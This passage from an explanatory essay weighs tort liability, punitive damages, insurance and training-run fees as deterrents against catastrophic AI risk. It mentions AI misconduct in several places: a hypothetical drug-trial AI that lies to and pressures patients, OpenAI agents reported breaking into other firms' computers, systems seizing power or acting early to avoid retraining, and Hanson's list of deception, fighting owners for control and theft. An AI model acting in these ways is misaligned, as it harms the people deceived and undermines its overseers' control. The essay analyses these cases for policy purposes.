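For example, if a firm worth $1 trillion creates a 1% risk of extinction, the expected loss is $800 trillion at the earlier figure of $10 million per life. The firm expects to pay at most $10 billion (1% of $1 trillion), or nothing if no court survives.

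| Deaths | Total loss | Expected loss at a 1% chance | What the firm expects to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $10 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
| 100,000 | $1 trillion | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| 10 million | $100 trillion | $1 trillion | $10 billion |
| 8 billion | $80 quadrillion | $800 trillion | Nothing, because no court survives |

If the firm cared only about damages, it would try no harder to prevent ten million deaths than to prevent 100,000, and it would not try to prevent extinction at all. Weil thinks most of the expected harm from AI would come from catastrophes too large to compensate, so he would make developers pay before one happens, through punitive damages and compulsory insurance.

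The limit on what a firm can pay also affects particular decisions, as in Ramakrishnan's example of the three safety programmes. If delaying a model would cut the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.9%, the delay would be worth $80 trillion to humanity on these figures. Even if a court survived to collect, the delay would save the firm only $1 billion in expected damages, so the firm would release the model if waiting meant losing $2 billion in sales.

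Shavell showed that such firms also do too much of the dangerous activity and buy too little insurance. If a firm with $1 billion in assets has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of harm, an insurer would have to charge at least $100 million to cover the whole loss. Without insurance, the firm expects to lose only $10 million, because it can't lose more than its assets. Full cover therefore looks like a bad bargain to the firm, since most of the premium would pay for harm that the victims would otherwise bear.

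### The value of a life

The $10 million figure is open to dispute because regulators derive such figures from the money people accept for taking small risks. If workers take an extra $1,000 a year for a job with an additional 1 in 10,000 chance of death, 10,000 of them receive a total of $10 million for one expected death. None of them would sell their life for that sum, so the figure probably cannot serve as a price for certain death, let alone for the death of everyone.

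The figure is also American, and people in poorer countries accept less money for the same risk because they have less. The total of $80 quadrillion is more than 100 times the wealth of all the world's households, so no one could pay it.

None of this makes liability an adequate deterrent. Even if each life is valued at only $100,000, a 1% risk of extinction is an expected loss of $8 trillion, 800 times the most the firm in the example would expect to pay. Counting future generations would widen the gap.

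### What victims could collect from Anthropic

A firm worth $1 trillion is realistic. Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). But victims could not collect that much, because the valuation depends on expected profits, and a disaster that killed many people would wipe most of those out. Shareholders can lose their investment but do not have to pay the company's debts.

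Cash is a better guide to what Anthropic could pay. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's money on hand at $131 billion before its share sale. Anthropic (2026) announced that it was selling about 956 million new shares at $83 each, which would raise another $79 billion before fees. The total of about $210 billion would cover the deaths of only a tiny fraction of humanity: 21,000 people at $10 million each, or about 105,000 at $2 million each, roughly the average a US government fund paid for deaths in the September 11 attacks.

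The victims would also have to share the money with other creditors. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic has committed to buying $895.4 billion of computing power. If Anthropic went bankrupt, its suppliers could resell much of that capacity, but they would still claim for the rest. If victims claimed $1 trillion, suppliers claimed $450 billion and all claims ranked equally, the victims would receive about $145 billion of the $210 billion, or around 14 cents for each dollar they had lost.

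Insurance might not make up the difference. According to the Irreplaceable Education Fund and its fellow plaintiffs, Anthropic warns on page 53 of its share-offering document, as amended on November 10, 2026, that a catastrophe could be too big for the whole insurance industry. In the original filing of October 26, Anthropic also warned that insurers may lack the necessary expertise, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

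The size of the industry makes this warning believable. The broker Aon estimated that the world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, had $715 billion in capital at the end of 2024. All of it would cover about 71,500 deaths at $10 million each, and it already backs policies for hurricanes and earthquakes.

Anthropic's own insurance cover is much smaller than that. *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026) reports the company's disclosure that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage". Its insurance did not cover all of a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). A copyright dispute is a different kind of risk, so that shortfall is weak evidence about cover for deaths. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI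 Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) is better evidence of the trend, as it describes insurers pulling back from AI.

More capital would not solve the problem if humanity went extinct. No insurer would survive to pay the claim, so an insurer that cared only about money would have no reason to charge for the risk or demand precautions against it.

### Missouri's judgment against China

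Missouri's lawsuit over COVID-19 shows how little a plaintiff may collect even when the courts and the defendant both survive. In April 2020 Eric Schmitt, then the state's attorney general, sued China, its Communist Party and several other Chinese bodies, including the Wuhan Institute of Virology. He pleaded public nuisance, and he pleaded abnormally dangerous activity over alleged virus research at the institute. He also claimed the defendants had failed to contain the virus and hoarded masks and other protective equipment.

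Foreign governments are immune from most lawsuits in US courts, so the trial judge dismissed the whole case in 2022. In January 2024 the Eighth Circuit revived only the hoarding claim, because a government can lose its immunity for commercial activity that directly affects the United States. The claims for nuisance and abnormally dangerous activity therefore failed before any court considered their merits.

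China did not appear in court to defend itself. In March 2025 the judge ordered the defendants to pay about $24.5 billion, three times Missouri's estimated loss of about $8.2 billion. Most of that loss was tax revenue, and the rest was extra spending on protective equipment. The award did not compensate any family for a death.

Missouri had not reported collecting any of the money by the end of 2025. It was still asking the US State Department to give China formal notice of the judgment, which must happen before Missouri can seize property. US law generally lets a creditor take a foreign state's own property only if it is connected to the claim and the state uses it for business in the United States. Farmland owned by a private Chinese company would not automatically qualify. Wuhan's city government, the virology institute and the Chinese Academy of Sciences have sued Missouri in a Wuhan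 court for about $50 billion, alleging damage to their reputations.

China could easily afford the judgment, which is less than 0.2% of its annual GDP. But liability deters a defendant only to the extent that a court can seize its assets. In Shavell's formula, A should therefore be the value of the property that Missouri can seize, which may be close to zero.

OpenAI and Anthropic have no sovereign immunity and own a great deal of property in the United States, so an American court could make them pay what they have. The case is therefore a better guide to a disaster caused by a government laboratory abroad than to one caused by either company. COVID-19 killed about seven million people by official counts, fewer than one in a thousand of those alive. At $10 million per death, the damages would come to $70 trillion, which no AI developer could pay.

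### Whether developers' own deaths would deter them

Developers could reply that they don't need the threat of damages to be careful, because extinction would kill them too. This reply has some force, since people's fear of death doesn't depend on courts or on whether their company could pay damages.

But Weil answers that people do not weigh their own deaths as heavily as everyone else's combined. A founder might value their own life at $1 billion, a hundred times the regulators' figure. A 1% chance of extinction would then cost the founder $10 million in expected losses, and everyone else $800 trillion. If releasing a new model carried that risk but added $500 million to the value of the founder's shares, the release would look well worth the risk to the founder. Most founders presumably also care about their families and about strangers, which narrows the gap between the loss they weigh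 and the loss to everyone, but does not close it.

Sam Altman said in 2016 that he prepared for survival partly because AI might attack people, according to the complaint by the Irreplaceable Education Fund and other nonprofits. OpenAI has since kept building more capable models. This does not prove that Altman knowingly accepted a large risk, because he may have thought the danger remote. Still, someone who prepares for a disaster presumably hopes to survive it, so the prospect of dying in it deters them less.

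Competition further weakens a company's incentive to withdraw. If five companies are racing and the total chance of extinction is 10%, one company's withdrawal might lower it only to 9.5%. Its founder would give up the business to reduce the risk by half a percentage point. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and accused them of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", quoted in City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Anthropic responded by pointing to its tests for dangerous abilities and its policy on when to slow development.

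Anthropic's filing supports part of Coxon's complaint. Mowshowitz reads it as Anthropic telling investors that it will lose to its rivals unless its AI can improve itself, and that it will not slow down alone. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that Anthropic also warns in the filing that models may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. A company that sincerely fears the outcome can still keep competing because it sees no safe way to stop.

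The most optimistic developer may also decide for everybody. Suppose ten founders would each accept a risk of extinction of up to 2%, and the true risk is 5%. Nine estimate it correctly and hold back. The tenth thinks it is 1% and goes ahead, despite fearing death as much as the others do. Philosophers call this problem the unilateralist's curse.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that, as a public benefit corporation, the company must balance its shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct materially affects. Its directors can therefore legally spend more on safety than Shavell's model would predict. But under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce this balancing duty, so the people in danger cannot.

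Financial markets don't supply the missing deterrent either. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) called the possibility of ending civilisation "a doozy of a risk factor" for a company selling shares. Two months later, Anthropic's shares sold for more than the top of the expected range. The buyers may have thought extinction very unlikely, but the price is weak evidence of what they believed, because shareholders already stand to lose their whole investment if the company goes bankrupt, and after extinction their money would be useless wherever they had put it.

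Even a developer terrified of extinction might do too little about disasters that most people would survive. If an AI-designed disease killed ten million people at random, each executive would have about a 1 in 800 chance of being among them. At $10 million per life, the disease would cause $100 trillion of harm, and $210 billion would cover about 0.2% of it.

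## Making developers pay before a catastrophe

Developers would have to pay for extinction risk in advance, because no one would be left to collect the money afterward. Gabriel Weil proposes that courts charge a developer for this risk when one of its systems causes a smaller accident. Weil would also require developers to buy insurance before they train or release a dangerous model, much as American nuclear operators must insure their plants. Cristian Trout, a researcher who now works for an AI insurance company, has proposed a government fee on each training run.

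### Weil's formula

Suppose a company asks an AI system to run a clinical trial of a risky new drug. The system can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it lies to some and pressures others. Several fall ill and sue. Weil uses this example in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* to illustrate a near miss, an incident that causes limited harm but could have been a catastrophe. The system was willing to deceive people to reach its goal, and its developer could not have been sure that the harm would be limited to a drug trial.

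Ordinary compensatory damages would cover the patients' injuries. Weil would add punitive damages for the catastrophe that the same system might have caused. Each plaintiff's share of them, S, would be:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

- N is the expected harm from disasters too large for anyone to collect damages, as a reasonable person would have estimated it when the developer trained or released the system.
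- CP is the plaintiff's own compensatory damages.
- CT is the total expected harm for which people can collect damages.
- EP measures how far precautions against the plaintiff's kind of injury would also reduce the larger risk. If precautions that halve the injuries also halve the larger risk, EP is 1. If they reduce it by only 10%, EP is 0.2.
- EA is the average of that measure across all the injuries for which people can collect.

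If the system carried a one in a million chance of extinction, N would be $80 billion at the earlier figure of $10 million per life. Suppose the system's lies caused $50 million of injuries, with an EP of 1, and a muddled dosage table caused another $50 million, with an EP of 0.2. The average EP is 0.6. The patients it lied to would share about $66.7 billion, and those injured because of the dosage table would share about $13.3 billion. The first group gets more because stopping the system from lying would also reduce the risk of extinction, and fixing the dosage table would reduce it much less.

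These awards add up to $80 billion, which is enough only if an accident of this kind was certain to happen. If such conduct leads to a lawsuit 10% of the time, the developer would expect to pay $8 billion for a risk that costs everyone else $80 billion. To make up the difference, the court would have to award $800 billion. Weil is unclear on this point. He defines CT as expected harm, which would be $10 million here (10% of $100 million) and would produce the $800 billion award. But he also describes estimating CT as working out how much harm the system actually did, which would produce only $80 billion. The larger award fits Weil's aim that developers should expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause.

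Either sum would be an absurd windfall for a few hundred patients. Weil suggests diverting part of the punitive damages into an AI safety fund.

### An award too large to pay

The $800 billion award is nearly four times the roughly $210 billion in cash that Anthropic would have after its share sale. A developer with $210 billion and a 10% chance of being sued would expect to lose at most $21 billion, about a quarter of the $80 billion. Weil designed the award to overcome the judgment-proof problem, but the same problem arises when the award is more than the developer can pay.

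This happens when the risk is still quite low. Even if a near miss were certain to come first, $210 billion would cover an extinction risk of only about 1 in 380,000. Weil told AXRP that a near miss might reveal a risk of 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million. At 1 in 1,000, N is $80 trillion.

The threat of such an award would still change a developer's behavior. Under present law, the drug trial would cost it $100 million. Under Weil's rule, it could lose everything it owns, so it would have a strong reason to prevent that kind of accident. But once the award exceeds its assets, the developer gains nothing by cutting the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.1%, because it would go bankrupt either way. It can reduce its expected liability only by making a lawsuit less likely.

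### Catastrophes without a near miss

Weil's proposal also depends on near misses happening, or at least on developers expecting them. AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, worried that a very capable system would either behave well or do something terrible and get away with it. Weil gave several reasons to expect warnings. A system might have no goal beyond finishing a drug trial, and so no reason to avoid getting caught afterwards. It might try to seize power and fail. It might also act too early because it expects its developers to retrain it and change its goals if it waits.

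The events of 2026 give Weil some support. OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' computers long before any of its systems could threaten humanity, and the victims noticed. But those agents were not trying to hide until they could defeat humanity. Weil concedes that if the most dangerous failures happen without smaller ones first, the proposal would deter developers too little and other policies would have to deal with those failures.

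Even when a near miss occurs, a developer might prevent the lawsuits without reducing the risk of extinction. Weil also acknowledges this danger in comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong. He relies on EP to limit it. Under the formula, a developer that prevents half the injuries but leaves the extinction risk unchanged still owes the same total punitive damages, divided among fewer plaintiffs.

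That protection fails if the developer prevents every injury, because then nobody can sue. Suppose the developer could spend $100 million on filters that stop all the visible accidents, or $10 billion on research that removes the extinction risk. Either would save it the same punitive damages, so a company that cared only about money would buy the filters. The formula gives developers the right incentive only if visible accidents are hard to prevent without fixing whatever makes the system dangerous.

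Developers might also conceal accidents. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) report in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that fear of liability can lead companies to hide the findings of their own investigations, and that this has happened after cyberattacks. An $800 billion award would give developers a strong reason to settle quietly.

### Asking a jury for the odds

A jury applying the formula would have to estimate N. Weil suggests that experts list the ways the system could have caused a catastrophe, then use tests to estimate the chance that it was capable of each and the chance that it would have tried. If there was a 1 in 1,000 chance that it could design and release a deadly virus, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that it would do so if it could, that adds one in a million to the total. The total is a minimum, since the experts may have missed some of the ways. The jury must ignore what the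 accident revealed, because the developer did not know this when releasing the system.

Weil does not expect juries to be accurate. They already put a dollar value on pain and suffering, which have no market price, and a developer deciding how careful to be cares about the average award. If some juries guess too high and others too low, the errors should cancel out.

But the errors do not cancel out when the developer cannot pay the higher awards. Suppose half of juries would award $20 billion and the other half $780 billion. The average award is $400 billion, but a developer with $210 billion would pay an average of only $115 billion. The range of possible awards in a real trial could be much wider, because experts disagree widely about the risk.

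Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, adds that developers may find good lawyers a safer investment than good safety research, because they can't tell which precautions would lower an award that depends on so many guesses. Weil answers that regulators have an even harder task, because they must judge how large the risk is, as a jury would, and also decide what developers should do about it.

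### Constitutional limits on punitive damages

American courts would probably not allow such an award under existing law. Punitive damages require malice or recklessness, and the developer of the drug-trial system may have been only careless, or not even that. Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on a disaster that did not happen. Judges could change both rules, but Weil considers this unlikely and sees no way for them to do it for AI alone. A state legislature could change the rules for AI alone, and could do it before the first accident, whereas courts have to wait for a case.

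The US Constitution is harder to change. *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Campbell* (2003) arose from a fatal crash that Curtis Campbell caused in Utah. His insurer, State Farm, could have settled the claims against him for $50,000, the limit of his policy. It went to trial instead, assuring Campbell and his wife that their assets were safe. When it lost, it suggested that they sell their house. State Farm eventually paid the full judgment, but the Campbells sued it for bad faith and won $1 million in compensation and $145 million in punitive damages.

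The US Supreme Court held that the punitive award violated State Farm's right to due process. It set no firm limit, but said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. It said higher ratios might be allowed when an especially outrageous act causes only a small economic loss. In the drug trial, punitive damages of $800 billion on top of $100 million in compensation would be a ratio of 8,000 to 1. A ratio of 9 to 1 would allow $900 million, about a tenth of one percent of what the formula requires.

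Utah's highest court had defended the award partly by arguing that State Farm would be punished in only one of every 50,000 cases. This resembles Weil's reasoning that a rare lawsuit has to make up for all the times when nobody can sue. The US Supreme Court replied that the Utah court's argument "had little to do with the actual harm sustained by the Campbells".

Four years later, in *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007), the Court considered a lawsuit by the widow of Jesse Williams, an Oregon man who had smoked Marlboro cigarettes and died of lung cancer. Her lawyer had asked the jury to think about all the other smokers in the state, and it awarded $821,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages. The Court ruled five to four that a jury may not punish a defendant for harming people who are not part of the case. Jurors may treat danger to the public as evidence of how badly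 the defendant behaved, but they may punish potential harm only if it threatened the plaintiff.

Almost all of Weil's $80 billion is for the risk to people other than the patient. The patient's own share of a one in a million extinction risk is $10. Even if a court counted the patient's possible death at its full value of $10 million, a 9 to 1 ratio would allow only $90 million in punitive damages.

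Weil replies that a statute would tell developers in advance what they might owe, which would address part of the Court's concern about fair notice. One can also reasonably argue that extinction differs from smoking. The Court worried that Philip Morris could not contest the claims of smokers who were not in court, and in the earlier case that several juries might punish a company for the same conduct. A developer could contest the extinction risk at trial with its own experts, and nobody would be left to sue after extinction. But a legislature that relied on this argument would need the Court to approve a ratio far higher than the 145 to 1 it rejected.

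### Hanson's foom liability

The economist Robin Hanson made a similar proposal in 2023 with a simpler formula. "Foom" is slang for an AI system that improves itself so quickly that its owners lose control of it. In *Foom Liability*, Hanson assumes that for each way this could end in extinction, there are many near misses in which the system fails to hide its plans or to escape. He would make developers strictly liable for such incidents and raise the damages as the incident came closer to the feared disaster:

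D = (M + H) × F^N

D is the total damages and H is the victims' loss. Legislators would choose M, a sum of money, and F, a multiplier greater than 1. N does not mean the same as in Weil's formula. It is the number of the following eight conditions that helped to cause the harm:

- the system was improving itself
- it acted as an agent
- it could do a wide range of tasks
- it deceived people intentionally
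- its owner monitored it negligently
- its values had changed greatly
- it fought its owner for control of itself
- it stole other people's property.

Suppose M is $1 million, F is 3, and the attack on Hugging Face cost that company $1 million. A court might find that four conditions applied, because OpenAI's agents could do many kinds of tasks, took data that did not belong to OpenAI and allegedly had little supervision. OpenAI would owe $2 million multiplied by 3 four times, or $162 million. If all eight conditions had applied, it would owe about $13.1 billion.

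A large developer could pay either sum, and nobody would have to agree on the odds of extinction. Hanson wanted a policy that would do little harm if the danger turns out to be small and a lot of good if it is large. Even Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known pessimists about AI, said he could imagine the rule helping if governments enforced it worldwide.

Weil objects that the formula is arbitrary. It gives a system that seizes control of itself the same weight as one that can do many tasks, and several of the conditions are matters of degree, so juries would still have much discretion. The damages also don't depend on how likely extinction was. The developers of two systems that each meet four conditions would owe the same amount for the same injury, even if one system were a thousand times more dangerous. Hanson's rule would therefore penalise warning signs of extinction without charging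 developers for the risk itself. With these values, OpenAI would owe 162 times Hugging Face's loss, which would also exceed the Supreme Court's usual ratio.

### Compulsory insurance

Both Hanson and Weil would require developers to carry liability insurance. In Weil's version, a regulator would use tests of a model's dangerous capabilities to estimate the worst harm it could do, and the developer could not release the model without cover for that amount. The developer would also need separate cover before training, based on the capabilities it expected the model to have. A LessWrong post that responds to Hanson's *Foom Liability*, and has the same title, proposes cover of $10 billion to $100 billion for the most ambitious developers.

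Insurance makes a developer pay while it is still solvent. In Ramakrishnan's example of the three safety programmes, the company chose the basic one. If it had to insure against the whole loss, an insurer would charge at least the expected damage, which was $2 billion with the basic programme and $200 million with the comprehensive one. The premium and the programme together would cost the company $2.01 billion for the basic option and $400 million for the comprehensive one, so it would choose the comprehensive programme, which is the safest.

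The insurance requirement would also restrain developers who think AI is harmless. Such a developer ignores the threat of damages because it never expects to pay them, but it would still have to convince an insurer, which loses money if it underestimates the risk.

An insurer would have no claims to pay after extinction, so it would charge for that risk only if the policy also covered punitive damages like Weil's. But some states, including California and New York, do not allow insurance against punitive damages. Weil would therefore use insurance for disasters that insurers can cover and punitive damages for anything larger. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) recommends the same combination. If a developer proved that it could buy $100 billion of cover, only risks above that amount would count towards N.

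### What insurers will cover in 2026

No insurer sells $100 billion of cover, and Weil said in 2024 that policies usually stop at around $10 billion. Trout and colleagues, who include employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and insurers, report that most insurance for AI agents is now accidental, because older policies for cyberattacks or professional mistakes neither mention nor exclude AI. Insurers have therefore taken on the risk without charging for it, though some have begun to add exclusions. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but in another survey only one in five businesses had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

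AI is difficult to insure even without the risk of extinction. Insurers normally set prices from past claims, but the length of the tasks that agents can complete alone is doubling about every four months, so last year's claims are a poor guide. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business uses, and a fault in one model could cause thousands of claims at once. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists the traditional conditions for insurance, which include random losses, a limit on the largest possible loss and an affordable premium. Extinction would be the largest possible loss, and losses from an attack planned by an AI system would not be random.

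Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer several billion dollars of cover for AI agents by 2030 if they share data and set common standards. They expect the worst risks, such as engineered pandemics and loss of control, to need special institutions.

Some evidence suggests that insurers can make their customers safer. In a German survey, losses from cyberattacks rose by about 70% over four years among insured businesses and by 250% across the whole economy. But the businesses that bought insurance may have been more careful anyway.

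An insurance requirement could also suddenly halt AI development. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers stopped covering terrorism, and many airlines and builders could not operate because their loans required that cover. The government then backed the insurers. If AI insurance were compulsory and insurers withdrew it after a serious accident, developers would have to stop training new models. People who fear extinction might welcome that, but the government would face strong pressure to waive the requirement or provide the cover itself.

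### The Price-Anderson Act

Congress faced a similar shortage of insurance in the 1950s, when companies wanted to build nuclear power stations but could not insure against a major accident. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped the companies' liability and has since become a layered system. The Congressional Research Service (2025) and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) give the current amounts.

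| Layer | Who pays | Amount for one accident |
|---|---|---|
| Primary | The plant's private insurer, which collects a premium every year | $500 million |
| Secondary | The owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme, but only after an accident | Up to $158 million per reactor, about $15 billion in total |
| Surcharge | The same owners | Up to 5% more, about $750 million in total |
| Above the cap | Congress decides whether to provide more money | No fixed amount |

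If an accident caused $5 billion of damage, the plant's insurer would pay the first $500 million, and the owners would pay about $47 million for each reactor they had in the scheme, including reactors at the other end of the country. If it caused $100 billion of damage, the insurer and owners would pay about $16.3 billion in total. Congress has promised only to consider further relief, so the victims would have no guarantee of receiving the other $84 billion, although Trout and colleagues describe the government as the third layer of coverage.

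Every nuclear plant owner pays for a bad accident at any plant, so the owners have a reason to watch one another. They set up their own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) reports that the institute once told a power company's board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that the company's two top executives had ignored safety warnings, and the two were dismissed as a result.

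Trout would adapt this system to AI. Developers alone would be liable, regardless of fault, for what Trout calls critical AI occurrences, events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Their liability would be capped, and they would have to insure against it. Trout doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers more careful, and thinks it would mainly reduce how much AI they built.

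Five developers could raise $200 billion by contributing $40 billion each, and Anthropic, at least, could pay its share from its cash. But they would probably have to pay at a very bad time, since a disaster caused by one of them would frighten customers and investors away from all of them.

People worried about extinction may want the law to encourage developers to build less AI, and a cap on liability removes that incentive. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that limiting what a nuclear company owes does not limit the harm an accident can do. The nuclear precedent also worked partly because the NRC licenses and inspects every reactor, whereas no US agency licenses frontier models. Deciding when the insurance applies would be harder too, since a radiation leak is easy to recognise, but *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) expects disputes over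 what counts as an AI incident.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues for an insurance requirement that would cover only catastrophes and encourage the largest developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Each member would then lose money if another had an accident, as the reactor owners do. A developer could not satisfy the requirement with an insurer that it alone owned, because it would be promising to pay itself. Trout works for a company that would benefit from more AI insurance, though the company did not fund the paper.

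A mutual insurer might well notice a member taking reckless risks, and its members would understand the technology better than an ordinary insurer would. But the members would also be competing with each other, and none of them would owe anything after extinction. They would therefore have a financial reason to prevent accidents that might cost the mutual $10 billion or $100 billion, but not to prevent extinction, except where the same precautions worked for both.

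### A fee for each training run

Trout's other proposal would charge developers for extinction risk before any accident. A developer would pay the government a fee before each large training run, based on how likely the run was to cause a disaster, and the government would compensate victims if one happened. The fee would depend partly on how much computing power the run would use. The proposal improves on an earlier nuclear scheme, in which the government's fee depended only on a plant's maximum power output and so gave its owner no reason to run the plant more safely.

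The government would estimate the risk by surveying experts, including the developers. To encourage honesty, it would pay more for answers that were more common than the group had predicted. If the experts guessed that 10% of their colleagues would put the risk above one in a million, and 25% did, those 25% would earn a bonus. An expert who expects most others to be honest then does best by being honest too. The government could ignore a developer's own answer when setting that developer's fee. The survey would still only measure what the experts believed, and they could all be wrong.

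The measures would charge very different amounts for the drug-trial system, which had a one in a million chance of causing extinction and a 10% chance of causing $100 million of lesser harm.

| Measure | What a developer with $210 billion would expect to pay for the extinction risk |
|---|---|
| Ordinary damages | Nothing |
| Insurance against ordinary damages | Nothing |
| Weil's award, limited to nine times the compensation | $90 million |
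| Weil's award, limited only by the developer's assets | $21 billion |
| A fee equal to the expected loss | $80 billion |

Only the fee would make this developer bear the whole $80 billion. The main weakness of damages is that a developer has already taken the risk by the time a court discovers that the developer cannot pay. The fee also avoids this problem, because a developer that cannot pay it cannot begin training.

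Weil prefers liability to a tax on AI because nobody can yet measure how dangerous a system is before its release, whereas an accident provides some evidence. Weil adds that a government able to measure the danger well enough to set the tax could simply decide whether to allow the release. Trout acknowledges that governments usually run such schemes partly to limit what they may have to pay after a disaster, and that they would owe nothing after extinction. Legislators would therefore have to adopt the fee to prevent extinction rather than to save the government money.

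The fee would effectively ban training models that carry the risks people worry about most. For a 1% chance of extinction, the fee would be $800 trillion. A developer with $210 billion could afford to train a model only if the experts put the chance of extinction below about 1 in 380,000.
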